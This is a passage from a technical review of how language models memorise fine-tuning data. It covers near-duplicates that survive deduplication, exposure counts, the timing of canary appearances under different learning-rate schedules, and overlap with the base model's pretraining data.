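1. A hash function assigns every *n*-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for the same *n*-gram.
2. For each text, the software keeps only the smallest of these numbers. Two texts have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity.
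3. The software repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions, which gives each text a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions at which two signatures agree is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.
4. It then cuts the signatures into bands, for example 20 bands of five numbers, and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole band.

With these example settings, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 gets through the last step with a probability of

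$$1-(1-0.8^5)^{20} \approx 99.96\%$$

For a pair with a similarity of 0.4, the probability is only about 19%.

Borkar and colleagues use MinHash with 5-grams of tokens and count two sequences as near-duplicates if their estimated similarity is at least 0.8. This is a strict standard for sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence has 124 overlapping 5-grams, and changing one token in the middle alters five of them. After two well-separated changes, the original and altered sequences share 114 of 134 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.85. After three such changes, they share 109 of 139, or 0.78, and no longer count as near-duplicates.

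The filter also misses passages that appear at different positions in two sequences. Suppose two sequences share 100 consecutive tokens, enough to fill both the prompt and the ending of the verbatim test, and differ in the other 28. They share 96 5-grams out of 152, so their similarity is only 0.63.

Borkar and colleagues print examples of memorised sequences that they drew at random from what remained after deduplication. Four of the 11 examples from PG-19 contain the same Project Gutenberg notice, and two of those four have exactly the same 50-token ending. The "deduplicated" results for these corpora therefore still include a good deal of repetition.

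### How much a near-duplicate contributes

Shilov and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2024, on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They had another model write 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, and planted each passage ten times in one of 100 public-domain books totalling 8.7 million tokens. One of the ten copies was the original, and in each of the other nine they replaced a fixed number of tokens, usually at random positions. After training the model for one pass over the books, they measured the membership AUC, using 100 similar passages as the unseen texts.

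| What the corpus contained | Membership AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

Nine versions with four changes each made the original almost as easy to detect as nine exact copies did. Even versions with about a third of their tokens replaced made it much easier to detect than it would have been alone.

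AUC isn't a good scale for saying how much one near-duplicate is worth, because it flattens out as it approaches 1. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, convert it into a number of copies. They train further models on 1, 2, 3 and up to 10 exact copies and record the AUC for each. They then look up how many exact copies would give the same AUC as the original plus nine near-duplicates. If that number is ν, the value of one near-duplicate is

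$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{10 - 1}$$

The formula subtracts 1 in both places because the original is always present. A value of 1 means that a near-duplicate adds as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and 0 means that it adds nothing.

The paper's headline figure is that a near-duplicate can be worth 0.8 of an exact copy. One original and nine such near-duplicates therefore have the effect of

$$1 + 0.8 \times (10 - 1) = 8.2$$

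exact copies. The detailed results show that 0.8 applies when 5 of the 100 tokens differ. It is not an upper limit, since the value with only one token changed is 0.90 or more. These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B with one of the three membership tests that the team used, with the effective count worked out in the same way:

| Tokens replaced, of 100 | Membership AUC | Value of one near-duplicate (ρ) | Effective number of copies |
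|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |

The value of ρ is nearly the same with the other two tests, with three other models (from Google, Microsoft and Meta), and across a range of learning rates. With ten tokens replaced, for example, ρ lies between 0.60 and 0.65 for all four models.

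If the same values applied to Noor and colleagues' secrets, a secret with one exact copy and nine near-duplicates, each counting as 0.8 of a copy, would behave as if it had 8.2 copies. Its extraction rate on Gemma-2 would lie between the 47% measured at five copies and the 88% measured at ten. Counting only exact copies would give a predicted rate of 0.8%.

It is less certain that the values carry over to extraction. Shilov and colleagues also prompted their models with the first 50 tokens of each passage and used BLEU to compare the output with the true ending. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average score was 0.31 after ten exact copies, 0.24 with five tokens replaced in each near-duplicate, 0.17 with ten replaced and 0.06 after a single copy. Near-duplicates help the model reproduce the passage. But replacing ten tokens removed more than half of the gain from the nine extra exact copies, so extraction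 may be more sensitive to small changes than ρ suggests. All four averages are far below 0.75, the threshold for near-verbatim memorisation.

### Shared wording and shared meaning

Shilov and colleagues found that near-duplicates increase memorisation much more by repeating the same words than by repeating the same content. Replacing ten tokens with random ones gave a ρ of 0.54, and replacing them with words that fitted the context raised it only to 0.65. Paraphrases written by other language models kept the meaning of a whole passage but had a ρ of only 0.13 to 0.34. The paraphrases that contributed most kept the most four-token strings from the original.

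Word order also matters. When the team rearranged pieces of the passage so that a tenth of all token pairs were in the wrong order, ρ fell to about 0.53. Inserting random tokens lowered ρ less, to 0.83 with one token after every 20 and 0.70 with ten. Scattering the same 20-token pieces separately through the corpus gave a ρ of 0.48. The models therefore learned something from the isolated pieces, and more when the pieces appeared together in order.

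Larger models may respond more to shared meaning. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates in pretraining as models become more capable. This is compatible with the finding of Shilov and colleagues, who tested no model with more than about 2.7 billion parameters. A translation can also be redundant in training without teaching a model to reproduce the original. A German version of a contract conveys the same terms as the English one, but it cannot show which of several English phrasings the lawyer chose.

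### Repetition in the six fine-tuning corpora

These experiments establish what copies can do. Borkar and colleagues' results indicate how much copies matter in ordinary fine-tuning corpora, where nobody planted anything.

One version of their memorisation classifier used only the number of exact and near-duplicates of each sequence and a measure of how compressible its text is. For Pythia on WildChat, this version reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for a version that instead used the base model's loss on each sequence. On FineWeb, the order was reversed, with 0.68 for duplicates and compressibility and 0.98 for loss. This suggests that duplication largely explains which conversations a model memorises, but explains little about which web pages it memorises.

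Memorised sequences might have more copies simply because text that people copy is also easy to learn. To separate the effect of copies from ease of learning, Borkar and colleagues compared each memorised sequence with unmemorised ones that looked equally easy to learn. They matched sequences to within about 10% on both the base model's loss and how much one training step on the sequence lowered that loss. For each sequence, they then counted the total number of times the 8-grams in its 50-token ending occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning corpus.

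The table gives the median totals for Pythia. It covers sequences that the base model did not already predict well and whose loss fell by a typical amount after one step.

| Corpus | Memorised | Equally learnable but not memorised |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (code) | 13,000 | 298 |
| WildChat (conversations) | 5,100 | 105 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 3,300 | 21 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 72 | 26 |
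| PG-19 (books) | 51 | 9 |
| Enron (emails) | 7,200 | 14,200 |

A 50-token ending contains 43 8-grams, so in WildChat the 8-grams in a typical memorised ending occur an average of about 119 times each elsewhere in the corpus, compared with two or three times for an unmemorised ending. One very common phrase can account for much of an ending's total, so these averages don't show how many copies of the ending the corpus contains. The figures for FineWeb and PG-19 are less reliable because they are based on very few memorised sequences.

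The Enron emails are the exception. For Pythia, the unmemorised sequences have more overlap than the memorised ones in three of the four groups into which Borkar and colleagues divide the corpus. They attribute this to templates, since emails of every kind share headers, disclaimers and forwarded text. When they counted 32-grams instead, the memorised sequences had more overlap in all four groups. In the group the model learned fastest, the median was 426 for memorised sequences and 109 for unmemorised ones.

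The length of a shared string matters because repetition reinforces a continuation only when the continuation stays the same. Eight tokens from an email header can precede thousands of different names and subject lines, so each occurrence trains the model towards a different continuation. If two emails share 32 tokens in a row, the earlier part of the string has the same continuation in both, so the second email reinforces what the model learned from the first. Counts of short shared strings can therefore overstate the risk of memorisation in a corpus full of templates.

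It is harder to say how much of the gap *between* corpora comes from copies. Pythia memorised about 7,000 sequences from The Stack and about 70 from FineWeb, not counting duplicates and text the base model could complete. The ratio is still about 100, compared with 171 in the published rates.

Copies could still be the main cause, because the team removed duplicates only after training. If a licence notice occurs 500 times in the corpus and the analysis keeps one copy, that copy still counts as memorised, even though the model may have memorised it only because of the other 499. The strict threshold for near-duplicates also leaves many altered or shifted copies in the data. A proper test would remove near-duplicates from each corpus, fine-tune again on the same number of tokens and compare the new memorisation rates. In their reported retraining runs, Borkar and colleagues instead removed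 either the sequences their classifier flagged or a random tenth of the data.

### Completing text that was removed

A model can also complete a passage that its developer has deleted from the corpus if near-duplicates remain. Suppose a developer deletes every exact copy of a 100-token passage but leaves nine near-duplicates, each with five tokens changed at random positions. At any given position, an average of 8.55 of the nine still have the original token, and any replacements usually differ from one another. The original token is therefore the best prediction almost everywhere, even though none of the nine contains the whole passage. The chance that at least one of them contains a particular 50-token ending intact is only about 23%.

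If all nine near-duplicates contain the same change, such as a misspelling that one website copied from another, the model learns the misspelled version instead. It fails the exact test on the original passage but would pass a near-verbatim one.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, removed the training sequences that the models completed, and trained again. The new models still completed some of the removed sequences. In some cases the corpus still contained near-duplicates of the removed sequence, and in others only short strings that overlapped with it. The team also built training sets that did not contain a chosen text but still made a model complete it.

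Common deduplication methods leave many near-copies in the corpus. One standard rule deletes any repeated string of 50 or more tokens. In a 2024 experiment, Shilov and colleagues found that four evenly spaced changes to a 100-token passage were enough to avoid deletion under this rule, and barely reduced memorisation.

In 2026, researchers examined SlimPajama, a pretraining dataset from which its developers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each. On average, each passage had roughly 4,000 further versions within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow the same template. Even after deduplication with the 50-token rule, about 2,500 versions per passage would remain within 20 edits. These figures show that near-duplicates can survive in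 large numbers, but they don't estimate how many a typical passage has, because the researchers chose passages that were already very common and scanned only 5% of the dataset.

Copies that survive deduplication distort counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a passage. If a passage has a hundred near-duplicates, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so its counterfactual memorisation is close to zero even though the model may reproduce it word for word. To measure what the model learned from such a passage, researchers have to remove the whole group of near-duplicates.

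## Over-exposure to particular texts

A model can train on a passage many times even if the corpus contains only one copy of it. How often the passage comes up depends on three quantities:

exposure count = copies × passes × sampling weight

The sampling weight matters when a developer draws on some sources more heavily than others. A source with a weight of 1 supplies training examples in proportion to its size, and a weight of 4 makes it supply four times as many.

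A passage therefore has an exposure count of 12 if it has 12 copies and the run makes one pass, if it has one copy and the run makes 12 passes, or if its only copy is in a source with a weight of 4 and the run makes three passes. Removing duplicates would lower the count to 1 in the first case and leave it at 12 in the other two.

A passage seen 12 times during fine-tuning is over-exposed only if the typical passage in the same run is seen far fewer times. Duplicate copies or a higher sampling weight can cause this difference, but extra passes over the corpus multiply every passage's count by the same factor.

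A corpus can also contain many duplicates without over-exposing the model to any particular text. Suppose a model makes one pass over a corpus of a million examples and memorises only the texts that occur at least ten times. Corpus A has 500,000 texts that occur twice each. Corpus B has 980,000 texts that occur once and 100 that occur 200 times each. Deduplication would remove half of Corpus A and only 2% of Corpus B, yet the model would memorise nothing from A and all 100 repeated texts from B. Those texts make up 2% of Corpus B if the tester samples from the full corpus, but 0.01% if the tester removes duplicates first.

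### The copyright statement in the COVID-19 papers

Lee and colleagues manually inspected the text that the COVID-19 model copied verbatim and found that most of the copied strings were frequent in the corpus. Their example is the BMJ copyright statement, which occurs 588 times.

If each training step reads roughly one document, the run's 44,000 steps made 0.275 of a pass over the 160,000 training documents. A passage that occurs in only one document then has an expected exposure count of about 0.28, so the model most likely never trained on it. The statement had about 470 copies in the training set, as estimated earlier, which gives it an expected exposure count of 470 × 0.275, or about 130.

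The earlier figure of about 220 exposures assumed that each step in *gpt-2-simple* reads one window of 1,024 tokens and that the average document has 600 tokens. The first assumption is doubtful, because a step can combine the gradients from several windows, a technique called gradient accumulation. Lee and colleagues do not report whether they used this technique. With five windows per step, the count would be about 1,100.

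The number of copies is also uncertain. The team drew 200,000 papers at random from a full collection of 500,000. They report 588 copies in "the Cord-19 corpus", which is the name of the full collection, and do not specify whether they counted only the papers they trained on. If they counted the whole collection, the training set would have held about 188 copies, or fewer if some copies were outside the opening paragraphs that the team kept from each paper.

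| Text read in each step | Exposures of a unique passage | Exposures of the statement, 470 copies | Exposures of the statement, 188 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.28 | 130 | 52 |
| One window of 1,024 tokens | 0.47 | 220 | 88 |
| Five windows of 1,024 tokens | 2.3 | 1,100 | 440 |

The estimates range from 52 to 1,100, but the model trained on the statement 188 to 470 times as often as on a unique passage, regardless of how much text each training step processed.

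Even 52 exposures may have been enough. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, 30 exposures (ten copies over three passes) usually made a secret extractable from two of the four models, at a tenth of Lee and colleagues' learning rate. But those models were about ten to twenty times the size of GPT-2 small, and larger models tend to memorise more easily.

Frequent passages also affect Lee and colleagues' results because their test lets the model write without a prompt. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would produce the statement as often as it occurs there. If there are 470 copies among 160,000 documents, that is about 29 per 10,000 generated documents, or about 12 if there are 188 copies. The detector found verbatim copying of any kind in 43 to 72 documents per 10,000, depending on the decoding method, so a few similar notices could account for all the copying. Lee and colleagues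 don't give the counts of the most frequent passages in the patent and arXiv corpora, so it is unclear whether those corpora lacked such notices.

Models can also memorise text that has few copies in the training data. Lee and colleagues also examined text that the original GPT-2 models copied from their pretraining data. One newsletter sign-up form occurred 9,978 times, but the median copied text occurred six times, and many occurred no more than twice. These figures count copies in a recreation of the dataset. If pretraining made many passes over the data, the models could have been exposed to each text many more times.

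### Memorisation over repeated passes

Repeated passes over a corpus expose the model to every text in it more often. Slack and Al Moubayed tracked this process in models from the Pythia, Llama and Mistral families, with between 1.4 and 70 billion parameters. They used 11 datasets, ranging from film reviews to biomedical abstracts, and compared results with and without the instruction that came with each example, such as a request to summarise an article.

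Memorisation rose before the best validation result in both the smallest and the largest Pythia model, whether they were trained with or without instructions. The validation measure was perplexity on held-out text for training without instructions and task performance for training with instructions.

A model can reproduce many training examples verbatim before its perplexity on held-out text starts to worsen. In the early passes, it is still learning the vocabulary and format of the new data, which helps it predict held-out examples, but the same updates also raise the probability of the training examples' exact wording. Held-out perplexity worsens only when the model's adjustments to its training examples begin to hurt its predictions on new examples more than they help.

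Slack and Al Moubayed also found signs of memorisation before the verbatim test detected it. They scored each example by the share of the four-, five- and six-token strings in the true ending that also appeared, in any order, in the model's output. For most datasets and passes, examples that the model memorised on the next pass already scored markedly higher than examples it never memorised. The researchers therefore tried stopping training once the average score exceeded 20 out of 100, which reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

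Exposure count did not fully predict which texts the model memorised in these experiments. After three passes, the model had trained on every unduplicated text three times but had memorised only some of them, and some remained unmemorised after eight passes. The content of the texts probably explains much of this difference, since some texts are easier to learn. To find out whether anything besides content matters, researchers have to train on the same text the same number of times under different conditions.

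### Canaries with a fixed exposure count

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI ran such experiments in 2026. In the simplest one, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models to rewrite rough emails in a formal style. They took four copies of each of 16,544 email pairs and shuffled them into a single sequence of 66,176 examples. The models trained on this sequence once, in 1,034 steps, at a constant learning rate.

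The team planted 64 canaries in the sequence. Each was an email from a fictitious sender, and its formal version ended with a random four-digit code. The rough version had "[redacted]" in place of the code, so the model could learn the code only by associating it with the sender and the message. Each canary replaced an ordinary email, so the length of training stayed the same. A code that ranks first again has the highest possible canary exposure score, 13.29, and a model that has learned nothing about the codes has a median score of about 1.

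The experiments were repeated on tasks where fine-tuning clearly helps, including TAT-QA, which consists of questions about financial tables, and Banking77, in which the model classifies customers' queries to a bank. On Banking77, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 56% to 93%.

More appearances led to higher scores in every setting, but the number required varied:

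| Model and task | Appearances of each canary | Median canary exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, emails | 8 | about 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, emails | 16 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Banking77 | 4 | 3.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Banking77 | 8 | 8.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Banking77 | 16 | 13.29 |
| Qwen3-14B, TAT-QA | 16 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-14B, TAT-QA | 32 | 13.29 |

With sixteen appearances, the typical code ranked first in two of these settings but only around 1,800th on TAT-QA. The base model, task and learning rate all differ between the settings, so the table doesn't show which of them matters most. The next experiments keep these fixed within each comparison.

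### When the appearances come

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same 64 canaries, showing each one eight times in either the first or the last fifth of training. The median score was 3.26 when the canaries appeared early and 6.80 when they appeared late. The typical code ranked about 1,040th in the early condition and about 90th in the late one.

The TAT-QA experiment rules out the possibility that the late canaries were simply easier to memorise. Half of the canaries appeared 16 times each in the first quarter of training and the other half in the last quarter, and another run swapped the halves. In 87 of 96 comparisons, a canary scored higher when it appeared late, and the median gain was 3.12 bits.

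The likely reason is that later updates partly overwrite what the model learned earlier. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the general rule that data a model meets later in training has more influence on it. The rule can fail when the learning rate falls during training. On Banking77, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared a constant rate with cosine decay, a common schedule in which the rate follows half a cosine wave down from its starting value. Each canary appeared eight times:

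| Learning rate | Appearances in the first fifth | Appearances in the middle fifth | Appearances in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

Under cosine decay, eight late appearances left almost no trace. The schedule makes this unsurprising. If the rate after *t* of *T* steps is

$$\eta(t)=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

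then it averages 97% of its starting value over the first fifth of training, 50% over the middle fifth and 3% over the last. An appearance near the end therefore moves the weights only about a thirtieth as far as one near the beginning.

The decaying schedule started at twice the constant rate, so the two schedules had the same average rate in the middle fifth, where the scores were also close (8.16 and 8.74). Because the schedules started at different rates, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decay.

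A further experiment used the same peak learning rate for both schedules. The team trained four models that read screenshots and planted canaries that appeared only twice. As the last appearance moved from the middle of training towards the end, scores rose with a constant rate but fell with cosine decay. Both trends held in every model and every repetition, which makes the decay itself a much more convincing cause of the reversal.

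The spacing of the appearances also mattered. In one of the four models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two appearances 125 steps apart led to higher scores under cosine decay than two appearances 16 steps apart, even when the second came at about the same point in training. This may be partly because the wider gap put the first appearance earlier, when the learning rate was higher.

A rough way to allow for timing is to weight each appearance instead of just counting it:

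$$\text{weighted exposure}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\eta(t_i)\,r_i$$

Here *n* is the exposure count, η(*tᵢ*) is the learning rate at the *i*-th appearance, and *rᵢ* is the share of that appearance's effect that survives the rest of training. If the learning rate is constant and the model forgets nothing, the formula's value is proportional to the exposure count. Late appearances count for more when the model forgets earlier ones, though a falling learning rate reduces their effect. The formula leaves out the other texts in the corpus, which can also change how much an appearance contributes.

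### Which other texts come with them

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries that appeared only a few times scored higher when other canaries in the corpus appeared many times. On TAT-QA, they first included each of the 32 canaries four times, and the median score was 1.07, about what a model would get without learning the codes. They then included each canary 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, rotating the numbers over four runs so that every canary had each number once. The median score for four appearances rose to 13.29. On Banking77, a similar change raised it from 3.95 to 13.29.

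These comparisons change both the mixture and the total amount of canary text. On TAT-QA, canaries made up 128 of the 26,418 training examples when each appeared four times, and 2,720 in the mixed runs. The screenshot experiment was better controlled in one respect, because the team kept the codes and positions of the less frequent canaries fixed and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median score then rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for canaries that appeared once, and from 9.97 to 14.29, the highest possible score in this experiment, for those that appeared twice.

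To hold the amount of canary text constant, the team trained Qwen3-4B on emails with two groups of 64 canaries, each appearing eight times. The canaries under test last appeared about 95% of the way through training, and the other group finished at either about 90% or about 99%. The canaries under test and their positions in the sequence were the same in both cases. Of these canaries, 86% scored higher when the other group finished first than when it finished last, with a median gain of 4.77 bits.

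A run without the other group had a median score between these two results. This suggests that earlier canaries help the model learn later ones, and that later canaries interfere with what it has already learned. However, the experiment can't separate these effects, and the team does not claim a mechanism.

The earlier canaries may help by teaching the model the format. Once it has learned that a formal email ends with its sender's code, it may need fewer appearances to attach a new code to a new sender. To test whether the format is enough, the team replaced the 64 repeated canaries with 512 that appeared once each. The canaries under test then had a median score of 1.16, compared with 7.21 when the repeated group was present and 1.91 when there were no other canaries, so seeing the format 512 times was not enough. The model may have to memorise some codes before others become easier to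 memorise, but each condition was run only once, and the result does not rule out other explanations.

### Two corpora with the same duplicate counts

The canary experiments suggest that two models fine-tuned from the same base could memorise different amounts even if their exposure counts match exactly. The counts match if, for example, each model is trained for one pass over its own corpus and both corpora contain the same number of texts that occur once, twice, ten times and so on.

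One cause would be the order of the data. If the training software shuffles each corpus, the copies of a passage spread roughly evenly over the run. If it reads the texts by date or by source, the copies may cluster. For example, if a company used an email disclaimer for only one year, reading its emails by date would put all the copies in one part of the run. A cluster near the end of training would increase memorisation of the disclaimer with a constant learning rate but reduce it with cosine decay.

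This probably does not explain the large differences between corpora that Borkar and colleagues found. In their experiments, the memorisation rate on program code barely varied between random seeds, and changing the seed usually changes the order of the data. If it did here, the order of a shuffled corpus had almost no effect on the overall rate, although it may have affected which passages the model memorised.

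Biderman and colleagues draw a related distinction between methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Some estimate what a text would contribute if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again, and others estimate what it contributed in the actual run. Researchers comparing two corpora need averages over many orderings of the data, but a person who wants to know whether a particular model will reveal their address needs the estimate for that model's own run, in which the timing of a few appearances of the address could be decisive.

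The similarity between frequent and rare texts could produce a more systematic difference. Two corpora might both contain customer records that occur four times each and other texts that occur 64 times each. In one corpus, the frequent texts are also customer records in the same layout. In the other, they are licence notices. If customer records behave like the canaries, the model will memorise more of the rare records in the first corpus, because the frequent records will have taught it to connect names with details in that layout. A developer who looks only at the number of copies would rate the rare records as equally safe in both corpora.

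Nobody has measured how large this effect is for ordinary text. The canaries all shared one format and each contained an unpredictable secret, whereas most natural passages are partly predictable. The exposure score can also rise even if the model never produces the secret. A direct test would be to plant the same rare records in both corpora and compare how many each model completes.

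## Text the base model already knew

Exposure counts cover only fine-tuning, but the base model may have already seen parts of the fine-tuning corpus during pretraining. Two models fine-tuned from the same base start with identical weights, but those weights may already predict one model's corpus well and the other's badly.

Perplexity roughly indicates how much corpora differ in this respect. After Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B, its perplexity on unseen text of the same kind was about 6 for program code and for conversations, 11 for mathematics, 18 for web pages and 19 for books. The model also memorised more of the code and conversations than of the other three corpora. However, models do not always memorise predictable text. The patent claims in the GPT-2 study were easy to predict, but the model copied almost none of them. In code and conversations, repeated templates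 could cause both the low perplexity and the memorisation.

### Three starting points

The base model may already reproduce a passage from the fine-tuning corpus word for word. The verbatim test can't detect any further effect of fine-tuning on that passage, but a tester who doesn't check the base model will count it as memorised during fine-tuning. By the earlier calculation, such passages probably account for almost half of Pythia's published memorisation rate on The Stack.

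In other cases the base model nearly reproduces the passage. For example, it might reproduce a software licence correctly except for the year in the copyright line. A few training steps can correct that one token, and the whole 50-token ending then counts as memorised during fine-tuning.

The base model may have learned only the style of the fine-tuning corpus. A model trained on many patents gives a high probability to "A system comprising" at the start of a claim, but it cannot predict which components a new invention has, so it has to learn those details from fine-tuning.

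A base model's average perplexity on a corpus doesn't show whether the model has memorised some of the text or only learned its style. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to an average loss of 1.6 per token. The model could have a loss of about 1.6 on every document because it has learned the style, or it could have memorised 36% of the text, with a loss near zero on that part and 2.5 on the rest.

### Inter-corpus similarity in the GPT-2 study

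Lee and colleagues hypothesised that text shared between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning corpus leads to memorisation. To test this, they had to measure how similar the two were. Comparing 200,000 papers with each of the roughly 8 million documents in GPT-2's pretraining data would take 1.6 trillion comparisons, so they instead measured the unmodified GPT-2's perplexity on each fine-tuning corpus. They took a low perplexity to mean that the corpus resembled the pretraining data.

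Perplexity was lowest for the patent claims, higher for the COVID-19 papers and highest for the arXiv abstracts. The amount the fine-tuned models copied from the pretraining data followed the same order.

The team then trained two new versions each of the patent and COVID-19 models. For one, they left out the 30% of documents with the lowest perplexity, and for the other, they chose documents without regard to perplexity. Both versions of a model trained on the same number of documents for the same number of steps. The table shows how many of 5,000 generated documents contained text copied from the pretraining data.

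| Model and decoding method | No perplexity filter | Low-perplexity documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, plain sampling | 37 | 20 |
| Patents, top-*k* | 218 | 133 |
| Patents, top-*p* | 125 | 86 |
| COVID-19, plain sampling | 13 | 5 |
| COVID-19, top-*k* | 173 | 92 |
| COVID-19, top-*p* | 118 | 60 |

All of these reductions except the one from 13 to 5 are statistically significant. But the test accounts only for chance in which documents a model generates, not for differences between training runs, which may be large. The original COVID-19 model copied in 2.0% of its documents under top-*k* sampling, compared with 3.5% for the new unfiltered version and 1.8% for the filtered one. The filtered model copied about as often as the original, which had no filter. The comparison isn't exact, because the original trained on more documents and for more steps. Still, with one run per condition,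 it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the filter.

Most of the reduction was also in copied ideas, which the detector identifies least reliably. Under top-*k* sampling, cases of copied ideas fell by 55 for the patent model and 70 for the COVID-19 model, while paraphrases fell by 30 and 11. In one example from the study, the patent model described a processor that carries out stored instructions, and the detector matched it to a passage in the pretraining data about instructions in a memory. Many technical documents contain phrases like these.

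Verbatim copying from the pretraining data had almost disappeared in the fine-tuned models before any filtering. Under top-*k* sampling, the unmodified GPT-2 small copied verbatim in 65 of 10,000 documents, and the three fine-tuned models did so in none.

The filter experiment was about copying from the *pretraining* data, so it doesn't explain why the models differed in how much they copied from their *fine-tuning* corpora. Lee and colleagues do not report whether the filter changed how much the models copied from those corpora. Perplexity doesn't predict the differences among the original models either. The patent model copied far less from its corpus than the COVID-19 model did, although the patents were the more familiar text by this measure. The arXiv model had the least familiar corpus and copied almost nothing from it.

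### How quickly the base model learns a sequence

Borkar and colleagues examined individual sequences instead of whole corpora. For each sequence, they took two measurements on the base model before fine-tuning.

The starting loss is the base model's average loss per token on the 50-token ending, given the 50 tokens before it. The one-step loss drop is how much that loss falls after a single training step on the sequence:

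$$\Delta L(x) = L(\theta;x) - L\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;x);\,x\big)$$

Here θ is the base model's weights, and the learning rate η is 0.00002. The team restored the original weights after each measurement so that testing one sequence did not affect the next.

They then divided the sequences into four categories:

- low starting loss, below 0.1;
- faster drop, for sequences whose loss falls more than that of 75% of sequences with a similar starting loss;
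- moderate drop, for those between the 25th and 75th percentiles;
- slower drop, for those below the 25th percentile.

The last three categories contain only sequences with a starting loss of at least 0.1. Each comparison uses sequences whose starting losses are within about 10% of each other, because a sequence that starts with a higher loss has more room to improve.

A starting loss below 0.1 per token means that the base model nearly reproduces the ending. The total loss over the ending's 50 tokens is less than 5, and each token that greedy decoding would get wrong adds more than 0.69, because the model gives the right token a probability of less than one half. Greedy decoding would therefore get at most seven tokens wrong. It would get at least one wrong, because the team had removed every sequence that the base model could already complete.

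The table shows how the sequences Pythia 1.4B memorised divide between the categories, after duplicates were removed. The figures for FineWeb and PG-19 are imprecise because they come from only about 70 and 43 sequences.

| Corpus | Low starting loss | Faster drop | Moderate drop | Slower drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 23% | 39% | 31% | 7% |
| PG-19 (books) | 14% | 56% | 25% | 5% |
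| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 20% | 61% | 16% | 3% |
| The Stack (code) | 18% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| WildChat (conversations) | 6% | 28% | 45% | 21% |
| Enron (emails) | 16% | 57% | 23% | 4% |

By definition, the faster and slower categories each hold about a quarter of the sequences with a starting loss of at least 0.1, and the moderate category holds about half. If learning speed were unrelated to memorisation, the memorised sequences would divide in the same proportions. However, nearly five times as many memorised sequences come from the faster category as from the slower one on The Stack, and about 20 times as many on OpenWebMath.

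In WildChat, by contrast, the memorised sequences split almost as they would by chance between those the base model learns faster and those it learns slower, and for Qwen and Llama the two shares are nearly equal. Among conversations with similar starting losses, how fast the base model learns a sequence is therefore almost unrelated to whether the model memorises it during fine-tuning.

Borkar and colleagues' examples show how much the starting loss varies. One memorised sequence from OpenWebMath comes from a notice on a website for people preparing for the GMAT, a business-school entrance exam. Its starting loss is 4.3 per token, so the base model gave the ending a probability of about 1 in 10⁹³. One step lowered the loss by 0.039, more than for 98% of comparable sequences. Even at that rate, the loss would take about 108 steps to fall to 0.1. The model still memorised the ending in one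 pass over the corpus, most likely because the notice appears on many of the site's pages.

A low starting loss does not prove that the base model trained on the text, because a model can also predict some text by following a pattern. For example, PG-19 contains a list that runs "Book Sixty-nine", "Book Seventy" and so on, and OpenWebMath contains a list of consecutive numbers.

The category can also depend on where a sequence begins. Several of the FineWeb examples come from the same cookie notice, but they fall into three categories because each starts at a different point in it.

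### Overlap with the pretraining data

To find out why some sequences are easier to learn than others, Borkar and colleagues compared them with the Pile, on which Pythia's developers had pretrained it. Pythia is the only one of their three base models with public pretraining data. For every 8-gram in a sequence's 50-token ending, they counted how often it occurs in the Pile, and then added up the counts. These are the median totals for all sequences in each category, whether or not the model memorised them:

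| Corpus | Low starting loss | Faster drop | Moderate drop | Slower drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 40,800 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| PG-19 | 35,000 | 116 | 113 | 113 |
| OpenWebMath | 1,800 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| The Stack | 97,500 | 637 | 223 | 114 |
| WildChat | 7,200 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Enron | 75,700 | 1,300 | 595 | 467 |

Sequences with a low starting loss have by far the most overlap with the Pile. Among the others, those the base model learns faster generally have more overlap, though the differences are often small. An ending contains 43 8-grams, so a total of 3 to 6 for FineWeb means most of them never occur in the Pile. The totals for PG-19 are nearly the same in the last three categories, possibly because the Pile includes PG-19.

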